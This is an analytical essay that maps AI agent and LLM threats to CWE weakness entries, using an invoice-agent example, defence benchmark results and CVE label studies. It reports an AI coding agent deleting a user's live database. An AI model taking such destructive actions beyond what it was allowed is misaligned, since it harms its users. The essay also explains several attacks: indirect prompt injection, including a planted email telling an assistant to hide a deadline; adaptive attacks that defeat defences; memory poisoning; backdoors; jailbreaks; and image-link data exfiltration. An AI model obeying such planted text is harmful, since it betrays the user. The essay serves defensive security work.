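A confused deputy is a program that someone tricks into using its authority on their behalf. The agentic list covers this problem under identity and privilege abuse (ASI03), which TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* summarises as agents unintentionally reusing, escalating or leaking inherited access.

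One version closely matches CWE-918, Server-Side Request Forgery. An invoice includes a link to further details, and the worker's web tool opens it from inside the company's network. If the link leads to an internal administration page, the supplier has used the worker to send a request to a page that outsiders can't reach. CWE-918 covers this whether the address came from a web form or an LLM. The tool should allow only approved sites or, if the worker has to browse widely, refuse internal addresses and repeat the check after every redirect. Refusing internal addresses doesn't stop an agent from leaking data by including it in a request to a public site.

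The broader entry, CWE-441 (Unintended Proxy or Intermediary), is also called "Confused Deputy". It covers products that forward a request without preserving who originally made it, and the standard remedy is to pass the requester's identity through to the target. This works when a clerk without access to salaries asks an agent for the salary file, because the file server receives the clerk's identity and denies the request.

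CWE-441 fits less well when the request comes from a document. Suppose the finance team asks the worker to process a supplier's invoice, and the invoice contains an instruction to pay a different account. The bank tool receives a transfer request on behalf of the finance team, which is authorized to make transfers. The supplier's instruction is in the same prompt as the team's request and has no separate identity that the program could pass on. CWE-441 would get only a partial grade anyway because it is a Class, but this mismatch seems a better reason for the grade.

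### Requests without a limit

Unbounded consumption (LLM06) mostly concerns excessive use of a model, which can make a service slow, unavailable or too expensive to run. It closely matches CWE-770, Allocation of Resources Without Limits or Throttling. The remedies are the size limits, timeouts and per-user quotas that developers already use for web services.

The developer has to choose the right unit for the limit, though. Suppose a short request to an LLM costs one penny and a request with a very long document costs £2. A limit of 60 requests a minute lets a user spend £36 an hour on short requests or £7,200 on long ones. The product therefore needs a limit on tokens or money too. That limit also stops two agents that keep sending a task back to each other, even though no attacker is involved.

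OWASP also puts model theft under this heading, because someone can send a model many questions and train a copy on its answers. CWE-770 fits that threat poorly, because an attacker can collect the answers slowly while staying within every limit and paying for all the usage.

### Leaked data and secrets

Sensitive information disclosure (LLM02) covers many channels besides the model's final answer. Respan lists tool calls, reasoning traces, logs, vectors and response times. Disclosure through logs closely matches CWE-532, Insertion of Sensitive Information into Log File. Agent developers often log complete prompts so they can later work out why an agent did something, and those prompts may contain customers' bank details. The remedy is to remove such details before writing the log, restrict who can read it and delete it when it's no longer needed.

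No entry is comparably exact for a model that reproduces personal details from its training data. CWE-200, Exposure of Sensitive Information to an Unauthorized Actor, is a Class that describes the exposure but gives little detail about the mistake that causes it.

Hidden context exposure (LLM08) concerns instructions and other material that the application adds to a prompt without showing the user. If this material includes a password, CWE-798, Use of Hard-coded Credentials, is a close counterpart. The developer should move the password to a protected store that only the tool's code can read, so that it never reaches the LLM. OWASP says developers shouldn't treat the rest of the prompt as secret or rely on it for security, so extracting an instruction such as "be polite to suppliers" doesn't reveal a weakness.

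### Messages without authentication

Agents and tools often communicate over a network, and developers may assume that nobody else will find the connection. If the bank tool in the invoice system accepts a transfer request from any program that can reach it, an intruder on the office network can send one without having to fool an LLM.

CWE-306, Missing Authentication for Critical Function, closely matches this part of insecure inter-agent communication (ASI07). The bank tool should require proof of identity, such as a certificate, before it acts. Related entries cover sending sensitive messages without encryption (CWE-319) and accepting a recorded message that an attacker sends again (CWE-294). Security engineers know how to test servers for all three weaknesses, and testing an MCP server is much the same.

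Authentication shows the checker only that a message came from the worker. If an invoice misleads the worker, the worker can still send a false report with a valid signature, and that report passes every test in the previous paragraph. The close grade therefore applies to forged messages, not to mistaken or manipulated ones.

### From a web page to a shell

Suppose a supplier publishes its invoices on a web page. The planner asks the worker to collect the latest one and extract its text. The worker opens the page with its web tool, and the program adds the page's text to the prompt. The LLM finds the name of the newest file and passes it to a second tool, which runs this line:

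```python
os.system("pdftotext " + filename)
```

An attacker has changed the file name on the page to `march.pdf; rm notes.txt`. The shell treats the semicolon as a break between two commands, so it tries to convert the invoice and then deletes the agents' shared notes.

The main mistake is in the line of Python, and it matches CWE-78. The damage depends on the worker's account. If the account can also read the mailbox and schedule transfers, so can the attacker's command, and CWE-250 may apply as well. Opening the page was fine, provided that the web tool blocks internal addresses. If it doesn't, the product also has CWE-918, although this attack doesn't use it. There was no prompt injection, because the LLM copied a file name as the planner requested.

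The repair is the ordinary one:

```python
subprocess.run(["pdftotext", filename])
```

This passes the file name to the converter without a shell, so the semicolon loses its special meaning. A name that begins with a hyphen could still be read as an option (CWE-88), and a name containing `../` could point to another folder (CWE-22). Saving the download under a name that the program generates is the safest approach.

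Now suppose the developer has replaced the converter with a general tool, `run(command)`, so that the worker can handle any file format. The web page says that the invoices need a special viewer and gives a command to install it. The LLM runs the command and installs the viewer, which is malicious. This attack starts when the LLM treats the page's text as an instruction, and the nearest entry for that is CWE-1427. Separating arguments doesn't help, because no one has inserted a second command into the first.

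Ordinary measures still help a lot here. The worker only needs to extract text, so a general shell tool is excessive functionality (CWE-749). Replacing it with a converter that only extracts text blocks the attack, even if the LLM acts on everything on the page.

The chain involves no ordinary software weakness if the page prompts the worker to do something it is allowed to do. For example, the page might state, without injecting any commands, that the supplier has changed banks and give a new account number. The worker then updates the supplier's record with the proper tool, through an account with the proper permissions, and sends the checker an authentic message about the change. None of CWE-78, CWE-250, CWE-749 and CWE-306 describes the failure, which is that the LLM trusted text it should not have.

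### Items without a close counterpart

Prompt injection (LLM01) and agent goal hijack (ASI01) therefore get only a partial grade. Data and model poisoning (LLM05) and memory and context poisoning (ASI06) also get a partial grade, because CWE has entries for accepting untrusted data but no dependable way to recognise data that will mislead a model.

Misinformation (LLM07) also partly matches a weakness, CWE-1426. The match is incomplete because many wrong answers have no record to check them against, and because OWASP's item covers people who are misled as well as programs.

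The last three items on the agentic list have no counterpart in CWE. In a cascading failure (ASI08), the worker might write an old account number in the shared notes, the planner might copy it into its instructions, and the checker might take the two matching numbers as confirmation. Every message is genuine, and CWE has no entry for mistaking a copy for independent evidence.

Human-agent trust exploitation (ASI09) occurs when an agent's polished explanation persuades someone to approve a harmful action. CWE-451 covers interfaces that misrepresent critical information, such as an approval screen that hides the account number. It doesn't cover cases where a clerk sees the correct account number but believes the agent's false reason for the payment.

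Rogue agents (ASI10) involve misalignment, concealment and self-directed action. Sotiropoulos and colleagues cite Replit's coding agent, which deleted a user's live database in 2025. Least privilege could have prevented the deletion, so CWE-250 (Execution with Unnecessary Privileges) is useful to designers of such products. But it explains only how the agent was able to delete the database, not why it did.

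| Threat | Nearest entry | Grade | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model output runs as a script in a browser | CWE-79 | Close | Encoding works whatever wrote the text |
| Model output alters a fixed database query | CWE-89 | Close | The program can pass values separately |
| Model output alters a shell command | CWE-78 | Close | The program can avoid the shell |
| Model output unexpectedly runs as code | CWE-94, CWE-95 | Close | The program can stop evaluating it |
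| Loading a model file runs an attacker's code | CWE-502 | Close | Safer file formats contain no steps to execute |
| An agent installs an altered tool package | CWE-494 | Close | Signatures and hashes reveal the change |
| A tool has unnecessary functions | CWE-749 | Close | The developer can remove them |
| A tool's account has unnecessary permissions | CWE-250 | Close | Least privilege applies unchanged |
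| A tool returns another user's record | CWE-639 | Close | The tool can check the record's owner |
| A shared index ignores document permissions | CWE-612 | Close | The search can apply them before retrieval |
| A web tool opens internal addresses | CWE-918 | Close | The tool can refuse them |
| A user or agent consumes without limit | CWE-770 | Close | Quotas work if they count cost |
| Logs contain sensitive prompts | CWE-532 | Close | The program can remove the details first |
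| A prompt template contains a password | CWE-798 | Close | The tool's code can hold it instead |
| A tool server or agent accepts anyone's requests | CWE-306 | Close | Ordinary authentication applies |
| Prompt injection (LLM01), agent goal hijack (ASI01) | CWE-1427 | Partial | No dependable way to neutralise free text |
| Data and model poisoning (LLM05) | CWE-345, insufficient verification of data authenticity | Partial | Authentic data can still be harmful |
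| Memory and context poisoning (ASI06) | CWE-349, accepting untrusted data along with trusted data | Partial | A false memory can look like a true one |
| Misinformation (LLM07) | CWE-1426 | Partial | Programs can check only some answers |
| Cascading failures (ASI08) | None | None | The error spreads through genuine messages |
| Human-agent trust exploitation (ASI09) | None | None | The failure lies in a person's judgement |
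| Rogue agents (ASI10) | None | None | Excess privilege explains the damage but not the behaviour |

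## Which threats match only in part?

Several threats to AI products exploit behaviour that a model learned in training, so a developer can't remove them by rewriting one line of code, as they can with a SQL injection flaw. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US standards institute NIST, defines most of these threats.

The taxonomy sorts attacks partly by what the attacker controls. An attacker with query access can only send requests to the model, while one with resource control can change documents or web pages the model will read. Training data control and model control let the attacker interfere before anyone uses the product.

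These categories describe attacks, but the first question in the grading test is about a condition of the product. The grader therefore has to identify what about the product lets each attack succeed. The other two questions are whether a Base or Variant entry describes that condition and whether the entry's advice works. Every threat in this section passes at least one of the three questions and fails at least one.

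### Indirect prompt injection

Vassilev and colleagues define prompt injection as an attack that exploits the joining of untrusted input to a prompt written by someone more trusted, such as the application's developer. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker uses resource control to plant text in something the model will read, and the victim is often the user.

For example, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. One is a fake marketing message that tells the assistant to mark an email about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. The user gets a normal-looking summary and misses the deadline. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes the public competition that included this scenario. In most of the competition's scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent took the harmful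 action and its final answer gave no sign of it.

*LLM agents security duality* (Xu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) calls the failure to separate instructions from data "instruction boundary collapse". This failure is a condition of the product, and the Base entry CWE-1427 describes it, if one accepts that the entry covers indirect attacks. The match fails only on the third question. The entry's main advice is to neutralise the input, and a comparison with SQL shows why that advice is weaker here.

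### Why prompts have no parameterised queries

Vassilev and colleagues write that LLMs don't receive data and instructions in separate channels, and call this a similar flaw to the one behind SQL injection. In December 2025, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argued in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that the comparison is dangerous because it leads experienced web developers to expect a similar fix. These positions are compatible, since the two problems have similar causes but the fix for SQL injection doesn't work for prompt injection.

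The remedy for SQL injection is a parameterised query:

```python
db.execute("SELECT * FROM items WHERE owner = ?", (name,))
```

The database works out the structure of the command while the question mark is still a placeholder, and only then uses the name. If a user types `name' OR 'a'='a`, the database looks for an owner with exactly that name and finds nobody. No string the user types can change the structure of the command, so the developer never has to decide which names look malicious.

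An LLM has no earlier stage at which to set the structure. A developer can put an invoice between tags that mark it as data, but the tags are also tokens, and how reliably the model treats the invoice as data depends on its training.

Completely separating data from instructions wouldn't always be desirable anyway. A database never needs to execute a customer's name as a command, but a user may well ask an agent to do what her manager's email requests. The email is then both data and a source of legitimate instructions, and the agent has to judge which sentences to act on.

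The nearest equivalent to a parameterised query is StruQ ("structured queries"), a defence that gives the model one section for instructions and another for data, and trains it to obey only the first. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) trained another model to write text for the data section that would make StruQ's model print a phrase of the attacker's choosing. They succeeded in every case they tested, usually with text that imitated the developer's instructions. StruQ gives weaker protection than a parameterised query because it relies on the model's training to keep data from being followed as instructions, while a database cannot run a parameter as a command.

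### What "neutralization" can mean in a prompt

Developers can fully neutralise the parts of a prompt that have an exact format, such as an invoice number. With free text, they can only make the model less likely to obey any instructions it contains. David C particularly distrusts filters that block known phrases such as "ignore previous instructions", because an attacker can keep rewording the request.

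Developers can also leave the text unchanged and limit its effects. David C suggests treating the LLM as an "inherently confusable deputy", which connects prompt injection to CWE-441, the entry for confused deputies. Developers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but he thinks they can only limit what a confused LLM can do. He quotes a rule from a discussion between developers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when an LLM processes information from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's level.

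In the invoice system, the LLM that reads invoices would then have no tools for changing bank details or scheduling transfers. It would return the supplier's name, the amount and the account number as separate fields, and ordinary code would compare them with the purchase order and the supplier's record. A planted instruction could still make the LLM return a wrong value, but the LLM would have no way to pay anyone.

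This design is somewhat less convenient, because suppliers do change banks and a person would have to confirm each change by another route. Most of its protection also comes from least privilege and output checks, which belong to other CWE entries, so it doesn't improve the grade of CWE-1427.

### How well the defences work

Many defences against prompt injection stopped almost all attacks in their designers' original tests, which mostly used fixed lists of known attacks or generic methods that took no account of the defence. Nasr and colleagues at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations tested 12 defences against prompt injection and jailbreaking with adaptive attacks. Their programs repeatedly proposed an attack, observed the defended system's response and revised the attack. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. The table shows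 some of the defences designed for prompt injection.

| Defence | What it does | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks which text the model should trust | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Above 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 96% |
| PromptGuard | Uses a second model to detect attacks | Above 90% |
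| PIGuard | Uses a second model to detect attacks | 71% |
| MELON | Runs the agent again without the user's request and looks for the same tool calls | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

On one benchmark's built-in attacks, the success rate had been as low as 1% against the first two defences and 2% against MetaSecAlign. The tests weren't identical, so the figures can't be used to rank the defences. Nasr and colleagues also ran a competition with more than 500 people. Together, the participants broke every scenario in a selected set, while the automated search broke 69% of them.

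*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports a smaller gap. On Qwen3-4B, a small open model, the best fixed attack on each defence succeeded 21.7% of the time on average, compared with 41.8% for the best adaptive attack. The paper attributes this to existing defences that check whether text looks suspicious instead of whether the agent is still doing the user's task, and to training examples that cover too few strategies. More examples don't necessarily help. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reports research in which training on more attacks left agents easier to hijack, and warns that a large collection may repeat the same attack many times.

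The leading models do much better than these figures suggest. In the competition that Dziemian and colleagues describe, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times, or about 3% of the time. The rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants could see the agent's conversation and knew which action they had to cause, so Dziemian and colleagues regard the results as an upper bound for attacks of this kind. But the number of successes grew roughly in proportion to the number of attempts, so further attempts kept producing successes.

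Later models have improved further. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, no attack succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in 129 test scenarios for browser agents. In a more general test by the security company Gray Swan, the attack success rate after 15 attempts was 2.0%, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. Anthropic says Mythos 5.1 is its most robust model so far on an external benchmark of indirect prompt injection.

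These results make prompt injection a smaller practical problem than it was in 2025, but they don't guarantee that attacks will fail. If the 129 scenarios were a random sample of what browser agents encounter, zero successes would still be compatible with a true success rate of about 2%.

How often attacks succeed also depends heavily on the setting. VentureBeat reported results for an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026. In a constrained coding environment, all 200 attempts failed. When the model operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the chance of at least one success within 200 attempts was 78.6%. With safeguards, the chance within 200 attempts was 57.1%. If every attempt had an independent 17.8% chance, an attacker would almost certainly succeed within 25 attempts, so some situations must be much harder to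 attack than others. A developer therefore can't infer from a model's overall score how safe it will be in a particular product, whereas a parameterised query works the same way in every product.

Defences in ordinary code can come closer to a guarantee. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine configurations against an adaptive LLM attacker, with more than 20,000 attacks over hundreds of rounds. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The only defence that did not fail was a filter in the application's code, which checked each answer before the user saw it and leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks.

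The attacker in that test was trying to extract secrets, so the application could check for exactly those secrets and block them. A filter can't recognise a wrong account number in the same way unless the application holds the right one. Placing a defence outside the model isn't enough by itself. PromptGuard and PIGuard are separate from the model they protect, but they are also learned models, so an attacker can fool them too. The dependable defences are fixed rules about outcomes that a developer can state exactly.

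### Jailbreaking

Vassilev and colleagues define a jailbreak as a direct prompting attack meant to get around restrictions on a model's output. Here the attacker is the user. They give two main explanations for why jailbreaks work. First, the model's goals conflict, so an attacker can use its tendency to follow instructions against its training to refuse. Second, its safety training is narrower than its general training, so a model may be able to process a request in an uncommon language or a simple code without having been trained to refuse it in that form.

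Xu and colleagues attribute both jailbreaking and indirect prompt injection to a model's failure to separate instructions from data. MITRE suggests in its note on CWE-1427 that jailbreaking may have a different root cause, which seems right. A user is entitled to give the model instructions, so the model can correctly identify the source of every sentence and still comply with a request it should have refused.

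The nearest entry is probably CWE-1426, because a successful jailbreak produces output that breaks the product's content policy. That entry doesn't describe the gap in the model's training, so the answer to the second question is no. The answer to the third is partly yes, because an outside monitor helps, but an attacker may be able to fool it too.

Current models resist most jailbreaks. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with four families of automated attack and 7,826 harmful requests. An attack counted as a success only if at least four of five judge models agreed. Disguising a request in a fixed way hardly ever worked, and most of the remaining successes came from attacks that adapted to the model's replies. A tester who tries only a list of known jailbreaks could therefore easily conclude that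 a product has no jailbreak problem.

### Adversarial inputs

An adversarial example is an input that someone has modified to make a model misclassify it or misbehave. For example, an attacker might add specks to a scanned invoice so that the model reads a 1 as a 7. The model has learned statistical patterns that usually give the same answers as human sight but don't always rely on the same features, so the attacker looks for a small change that affects the model's answer but not a person's. An attacker with a copy of the model can calculate which changes to make. Others can query the model repeatedly, or develop the attack on a different model and hope that it also works on the target.

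CWE-1039 passes on the first question because it covers this threat and states it as a condition of the product. It fails on the second because it is a Class, and on the third because altered inputs are so hard to detect. Vassilev and colleagues cite Florian Tramèr's proof that detecting adversarial examples is equivalent to classifying them robustly, which means that a developer who could build the detector could also build a model that didn't need it. Training on altered inputs can help, though Vassilev and colleagues warn that a model optimised for robustness may become less accurate on ordinary inputs.

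### False entries in an agent's memory

Suppose a supplier's email in March contains the sentence "We have changed banks, so please keep this new account number on file." A worker agent saves the number in its notes. In May, the agent reads those notes while paying a different, genuine invoice and sends the money to the new account. Nobody attacks the system in May, and the false entry is now a note the agent wrote in its own words.

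Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, stresses this delay. A document that an agent finds in a routine web search can corrupt its long-term memory and influence an unrelated session weeks later, with no detectable anomaly at either point. Planting the entry may not be difficult. Chu cites MINJA, a technique that injects entries using only ordinary queries to the agent and succeeds 98.2% of the time, though an injected entry doesn't always lead to a harmful action. In a review of 116 papers, Chu found no benchmark that tests attacks across sessions, so nobody yet knows how well defences against them work.

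The NIST taxonomy has no separate category for an agent's memory. Its closest category is knowledge base poisoning, a form of indirect prompt injection in which the attacker adds a document to a collection that the model searches.

CWE-349, which covers accepting untrusted data along with trusted data, is a Base entry and describes the product's mistake fairly well. The resulting advice is to keep the two kinds of data apart, for example by recording the source of every note. This is hard because the LLM writes its notes by summarising a prompt that mixes several sources, and the program can't trace a given sentence to its source. The program could mark a note as untrusted whenever any part of the prompt came from outside, but in a system that reads invoices all day, nearly every note would soon carry that mark. The entry therefore partly fails the third question, and the most important checks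 are again those on the payment itself.

### Poisoned training data and backdoors

In data poisoning, an attacker controls part of a model's training data. One common aim is to create a backdoor, which makes the model behave as the attacker wishes when an input contains a particular pattern, called a trigger. The attacker adds examples that pair the trigger with the unwanted behaviour, and training builds the association into the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output. A coding model might write insecure code whenever it sees a certain phrase, but pass ordinary tests because they don't include that phrase.

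An attacker can also alter a model directly to insert a backdoor, then offer the model for others to use. Vassilev and colleagues call this model poisoning and cite studies in which backdoors survived later fine-tuning and further safety training.

The nearest entry for poisoned data is CWE-345, insufficient verification of data authenticity. It fails the second question because it is a Class. It also covers only part of the problem, because an authentic file may already contain the attacker's examples. Filtering may remove some of them, but Vassilev and colleagues say that poisoned samples may be very difficult to find in a large collection.

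A backdoor also resembles CWE-511, Logic/Time Bomb, a Base entry for code that does damage when a certain condition holds. The two behave in much the same way, but a reviewer can look for a logic bomb by reading the code. Vassilev and colleagues note that organisations may not be able to audit a model's weights as they often can open-source software. They also cite a theoretical method for building undetectable backdoors, though it has not been shown to be practical. The match therefore fails on the third question, even if weights count as a kind of code.

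### Can a learned flaw be a weakness?

MITRE makes a strong argument that CWE describes insecure behaviour, whatever produced it. CWE already contains weaknesses in circuits and configuration files, and a model's weights are as much a part of the product as either. If a model often follows instructions in invoices, testers can demonstrate the behaviour, identify which version has it and replace that version. In CWE-1427, MITRE lists training as a point where the weakness can arise if the training doesn't account for malicious inputs.

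A learned flaw can therefore pass the first question, and MITRE can deal with the second by writing more Base entries, but the argument does not help answer the third.

MITRE's argument is harder to apply to data poisoning, because the flaw may begin in a dataset that no product vendor controls. Vassilev and colleagues write that usually no single entity controls all the data behind a foundation model, a general model that other developers build on. A dataset may be only a list of links to pages on other people's servers. If the owner of a listed web domain gives it up, an attacker can buy it and replace the page. A model's maker might then train on that page, and the company in the invoice example might build its system on the model.

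The dataset's publisher could have released a hash of each page, and the model's maker could have checked the pages against the hashes before training. Skipping these steps is an ordinary mistake with a standard fix, and CWE-345 covers it well enough.

If the attacker's page was already there when the publisher compiled the list, every hash matches. The finished model still has a behaviour that someone could describe, as MITRE's argument requires, but the mistake is much harder to name. "The developer trained the model on data it had not fully vetted" is true of almost every large model, so, like "the product does not prevent data theft", it doesn't distinguish products whose developers made a mistake from the rest.

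Narrower statements would be more useful. Developers also train models on examples and ratings from large numbers of people, which gives attackers another way to tamper with the models. Some developers, but not all, make the mistake of accepting these contributions from anonymous people without review, and that mistake would probably make a good Base entry.

None of this helps the company at the end of the chain, which can't inspect the data or audit the weights. Vassilev and colleagues advise developers in this position to treat the model as an untrusted component and limit the harm its output can do. If the invoice system pays whatever account number the model returns, the company's own software has a weakness, CWE-1426, whether the wrong number came from a poisoned dataset, a planted instruction or an ordinary error.

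## What do published vulnerability records show?

Published vulnerability records describe flaws that people have found in real products, whereas OWASP's lists and NIST's taxonomy cover threats that experts expect. Someone has assigned a CWE label to most of these records, so the labels are a practical test of how well CWE fits AI products, but only for threats that get reported.

### GitHub advisories for LLM software

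GitHub keeps a database of advisories about flaws in open-source packages. Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild*, searched the advisories from January 2025 to January 2026 for words such as "gpt", "langchain" and "mcp". They found 295, affecting 133 packages. They read each package's documentation because the advisories have no field for whether an LLM is involved. Of these packages, 84 were mainly for running or coordinating LLMs, and they accounted for 226 of the advisories. Another 34 advisories concerned supporting software such as vector databases, and the remaining 35 concerned packages that had little to do with LLMs.

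The 295 advisories carry 99 different CWE labels, of which these are the ten commonest:

| CWE entry | Occurrences |
|---|---|
| CWE-94, code injection | 24 |
| CWE-77, command injection | 22 |
| CWE-502, unsafe deserialization | 22 |
| CWE-78, operating-system command injection | 19 |
| CWE-79, cross-site scripting | 19 |
| CWE-22, path traversal | 18 |
| CWE-1333, search patterns that take extremely long on some text | 14 |
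| CWE-770, allocation of resources without limits | 12 |
| CWE-89, SQL injection | 11 |
| CWE-400, uncontrolled resource consumption | 11 |

None of the ten is specific to AI. Shifat and colleagues conclude that there is no evidence of new LLM-specific weakness classes at the code level.

These figures are good evidence that ordinary mistakes are common in LLM software, but not that new ones are absent. Publishers choose their labels from CWE, so a count of labels can't reveal a kind of mistake that CWE doesn't list. They would file a new kind of flaw under the nearest existing entry, or under a broad Class such as CWE-77, where MITRE told analysts to put most prompt injection before CWE-1427 existed.

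### What the labels leave out

Shifat and colleagues also randomly sampled 100 advisories from the packages definitely or possibly linked to LLMs. Two of the researchers independently assigned each advisory to one or more risks in OWASP's 2025 LLM list. They agreed well, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.76 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect).

Supply chain risks appeared in 44 advisories, excessive agency in 20 and prompt injection in 18. The supply chain count is probably high partly because GitHub's advisories are about packages that other developers build on. Sensitive information disclosure and unbounded consumption each appeared in 17, improper output handling in 12 and poisoning in 7. The researchers found more than one risk in 37 advisories.

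Seven advisories combined prompt injection, improper output handling and excessive agency. In one, the attacker's prompt influences the arguments that an LLM passes to a tool, the program doesn't check those arguments, and an endpoint executes them as a command. Shifat and colleagues found the same path in a deployment of the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Command injection is a correct label for such a flaw, but readers can't tell from the label alone that the attack passes through a model.

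A search for CWE-1427, the entry for prompt injection, would have missed at least 15 of the 18 prompt injection advisories in Shifat and colleagues' data. They list every pairing of an OWASP risk with a CWE entry that occurred at least four times. Prompt injection appears with CWE-77 five times and with CWE-79 four times, but its pairing with CWE-1427 isn't on the list, so at most three of the advisories can have carried that label.

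The publishers may well have chosen a sensible label, since fixing the command injection removes the vulnerability whatever the prompt contained. CWE labels aren't designed to record how the attack reached the vulnerable code, so that information is missing.

Even the OWASP labels can be misleading. Four of the seven advisories labelled as poisoning carry CWE-502, so they seem to involve files that run code when a program loads them, rather than data that teaches a model a hidden behaviour.

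### A search of 128,000 CVEs

A broader study, Maugeri's *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs* (2025), found a similar balance between ordinary and AI-specific flaws. It used a system of LLM agents to sort about 128,000 CVE records from 2021 to 2025 into three classes: unrelated to AI, traditional flaws in the AI supply chain, and adversarial AI. The system then matched the adversarial records to NIST's taxonomy of attacks.

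About 1.57% of the records (roughly 2,000) were classed as relevant to AI. Supply chain flaws, which are ordinary mistakes in software that supports AI, made up 1.05% of all records (about 1,340), or two thirds of the AI-relevant ones. Adversarial AI made up the other 0.52% (about 670).

These figures depend on the classifier's accuracy, particularly because the target classes are so rare. If it had wrongly flagged just 1% of the unrelated records, it would have added about 1,260 false cases, more than half the reported total. The two-to-one ratio also depends on how the classes are separated, since a prompt injection that ends in a shell command could reasonably go in either.

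Maugeri found that records with adversarial implications became more common from 2024, but that some categories in NIST's taxonomy had few examples. Maugeri recommends more research on those categories and more detailed reports. CVE records often describe a flaw too briefly for readers to classify it, as one from GitLab does.

### GitLab: an attack and an impact

CVE-2024-3303 is a vulnerability in the Enterprise Edition of GitLab, a platform where teams store code and discuss problems, which GitLab calls issues. According to the description in GCVE's copy of the record, which lists the affected versions, an attacker could "exfiltrate contents of a private issue using prompt injection". The vulnerability has a severity score of 6.4 out of 10.

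Prompt injection is the attack and the leaked issue is the impact, but the description doesn't identify GitLab's mistake. The product might have mixed an outsider's text with its own instructions, which would be CWE-1427. Or it might have let the assistant send data to any address, or read private issues while working on public ones. Each mistake needs a different fix, so developers of other products can't tell from the description which one to avoid.

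### Eclipse Theia: two labels, one of them more useful

Eclipse Theia is a framework for building code editors and includes an AI agent. Before version 1.71.0, it automatically loaded any file matching the pattern `.prompts/*.prompttemplate` in the folder a developer had opened. These files could replace the agent's system prompt, which holds its standing instructions. An attacker only had to publish a code repository containing such a file and get someone to open the repository.

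The attacker could then steal data by having the agent write an image link with the data in its address. When the editor tried to display the image, it would send the data to the attacker's server. The attacker could also run commands through Theia's task definitions.

The June 2026 record for this flaw, CVE-2026-46580, lists both CWE-1427 and CWE-829 (Inclusion of Functionality from Untrusted Control Sphere), according to GCVE's *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting*. CWE-829 leads to a much better fix, in which the editor refuses to load prompt templates until the user marks the folder as trusted. The editor then doesn't have to judge whether the templates' text looks malicious. CWE-829 is a close counterpart for this flaw, and CWE-1427 is only a partial one.

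The pair also fits what MITRE's mapping note for CWE-1427 says about untrustworthy sources.

### Kiro Web: a flaw that depends on the model

On 25 November 2026, Amazon published CVE-2026-136267, a vulnerability in Kiro Web, a hosted service in which agents write code. Kiro Web didn't properly clean content that mixed data with markup. If an agent repeated an attacker's content back to the user, the attacker could run commands in the user's development environment. *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting*, a page from CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, reproduces the record, which lists both CWE-1427 and CWE-78.

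The flaw appeared only with certain models, including DeepSeek v3.2, GLM-5 and Qwen3-coder-next. This is probably because those models write their tool calls as marked-up text, and Kiro Web treated quoted markup as a real call. If so, the developer could fix the flaw reliably, because tool-call markup has an exact format that a program can escape, like quotation marks in SQL.

The record's structured fields give the product and the affected dates, but it names the models only in the free text. Software that relies on those fields would treat every installation of a release alike, even though whether the attack works depends on the model used.

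### How many records carry the AI labels

CIRCL listed 32 CVEs under CWE-1427 in early December 2026, the newest from 3 December. GCVE had listed 19 in mid-October, so the number seems to be growing quickly, although counts differ between trackers. vuln.today's *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting* listed only 17 in November, fewer than GCVE had listed weeks earlier.

In 2026, GCVE's *Improper Validation of Generative AI Output* listed three records for CWE-1426, all with 2025 identifiers. MITRE discourages analysts from using this entry, which helps explain the low number. CWE-1434 may have none, since MITRE knew of no clear example when it published the entry.

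These numbers are tiny compared with the 48,171 CVEs issued in 2025, a total reported in Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026), which also reported a forecast of about 70,000 for 2026. They are small even compared with Maugeri's estimate of 670 adversarial AI records. That estimate includes attacks other than prompt injection, and many of the records are older than CWE-1427, so the gap isn't all due to poor labelling. Still, the count under CWE-1427 is not a reliable estimate of how common prompt injection is.

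### Wrong labels

Some of the 32 records have nothing to do with LLMs. CVE-2026-106020, for example, concerns an installer from Johnson Controls, a maker of building-control equipment. The attack is search-order hijacking, in which a program looks for a file in several places and the attacker puts a malicious one where the program will find it first. The description nevertheless lists the cause as improper neutralisation of input for an LLM. It reads like the official name of CWE-1427 joined to the name of the attack pattern, so someone may have generated it from the labels.

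CWE-427, Uncontrolled Search Path Element, covers this mistake, and its number is one digit shorter than the one recorded. Whoever assigned the number probably meant CWE-427, although nothing in the record confirms this.

IBM seems to have made the same error in CVE-2026-124158, from December. Its operating system IBM i called a library without specifying its location, so a user could run their own code with administrator privileges. CWE-427 fits that flaw too. Both companies used the same version of the record editor Vulnogram, so perhaps someone typed 427 and picked the wrong suggestion. CISA added its own assessment to each record without correcting the label.

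These two records are among the ten with the highest numbers in CIRCL's list. Ten records are too few to estimate an error rate, but two errors are enough to distort a total of 32. An error in one record also easily spreads to other databases. For example, vuln.today counts the Johnson Controls flaw under prompt injection, even though it correctly describes the flaw as search-order hijacking.

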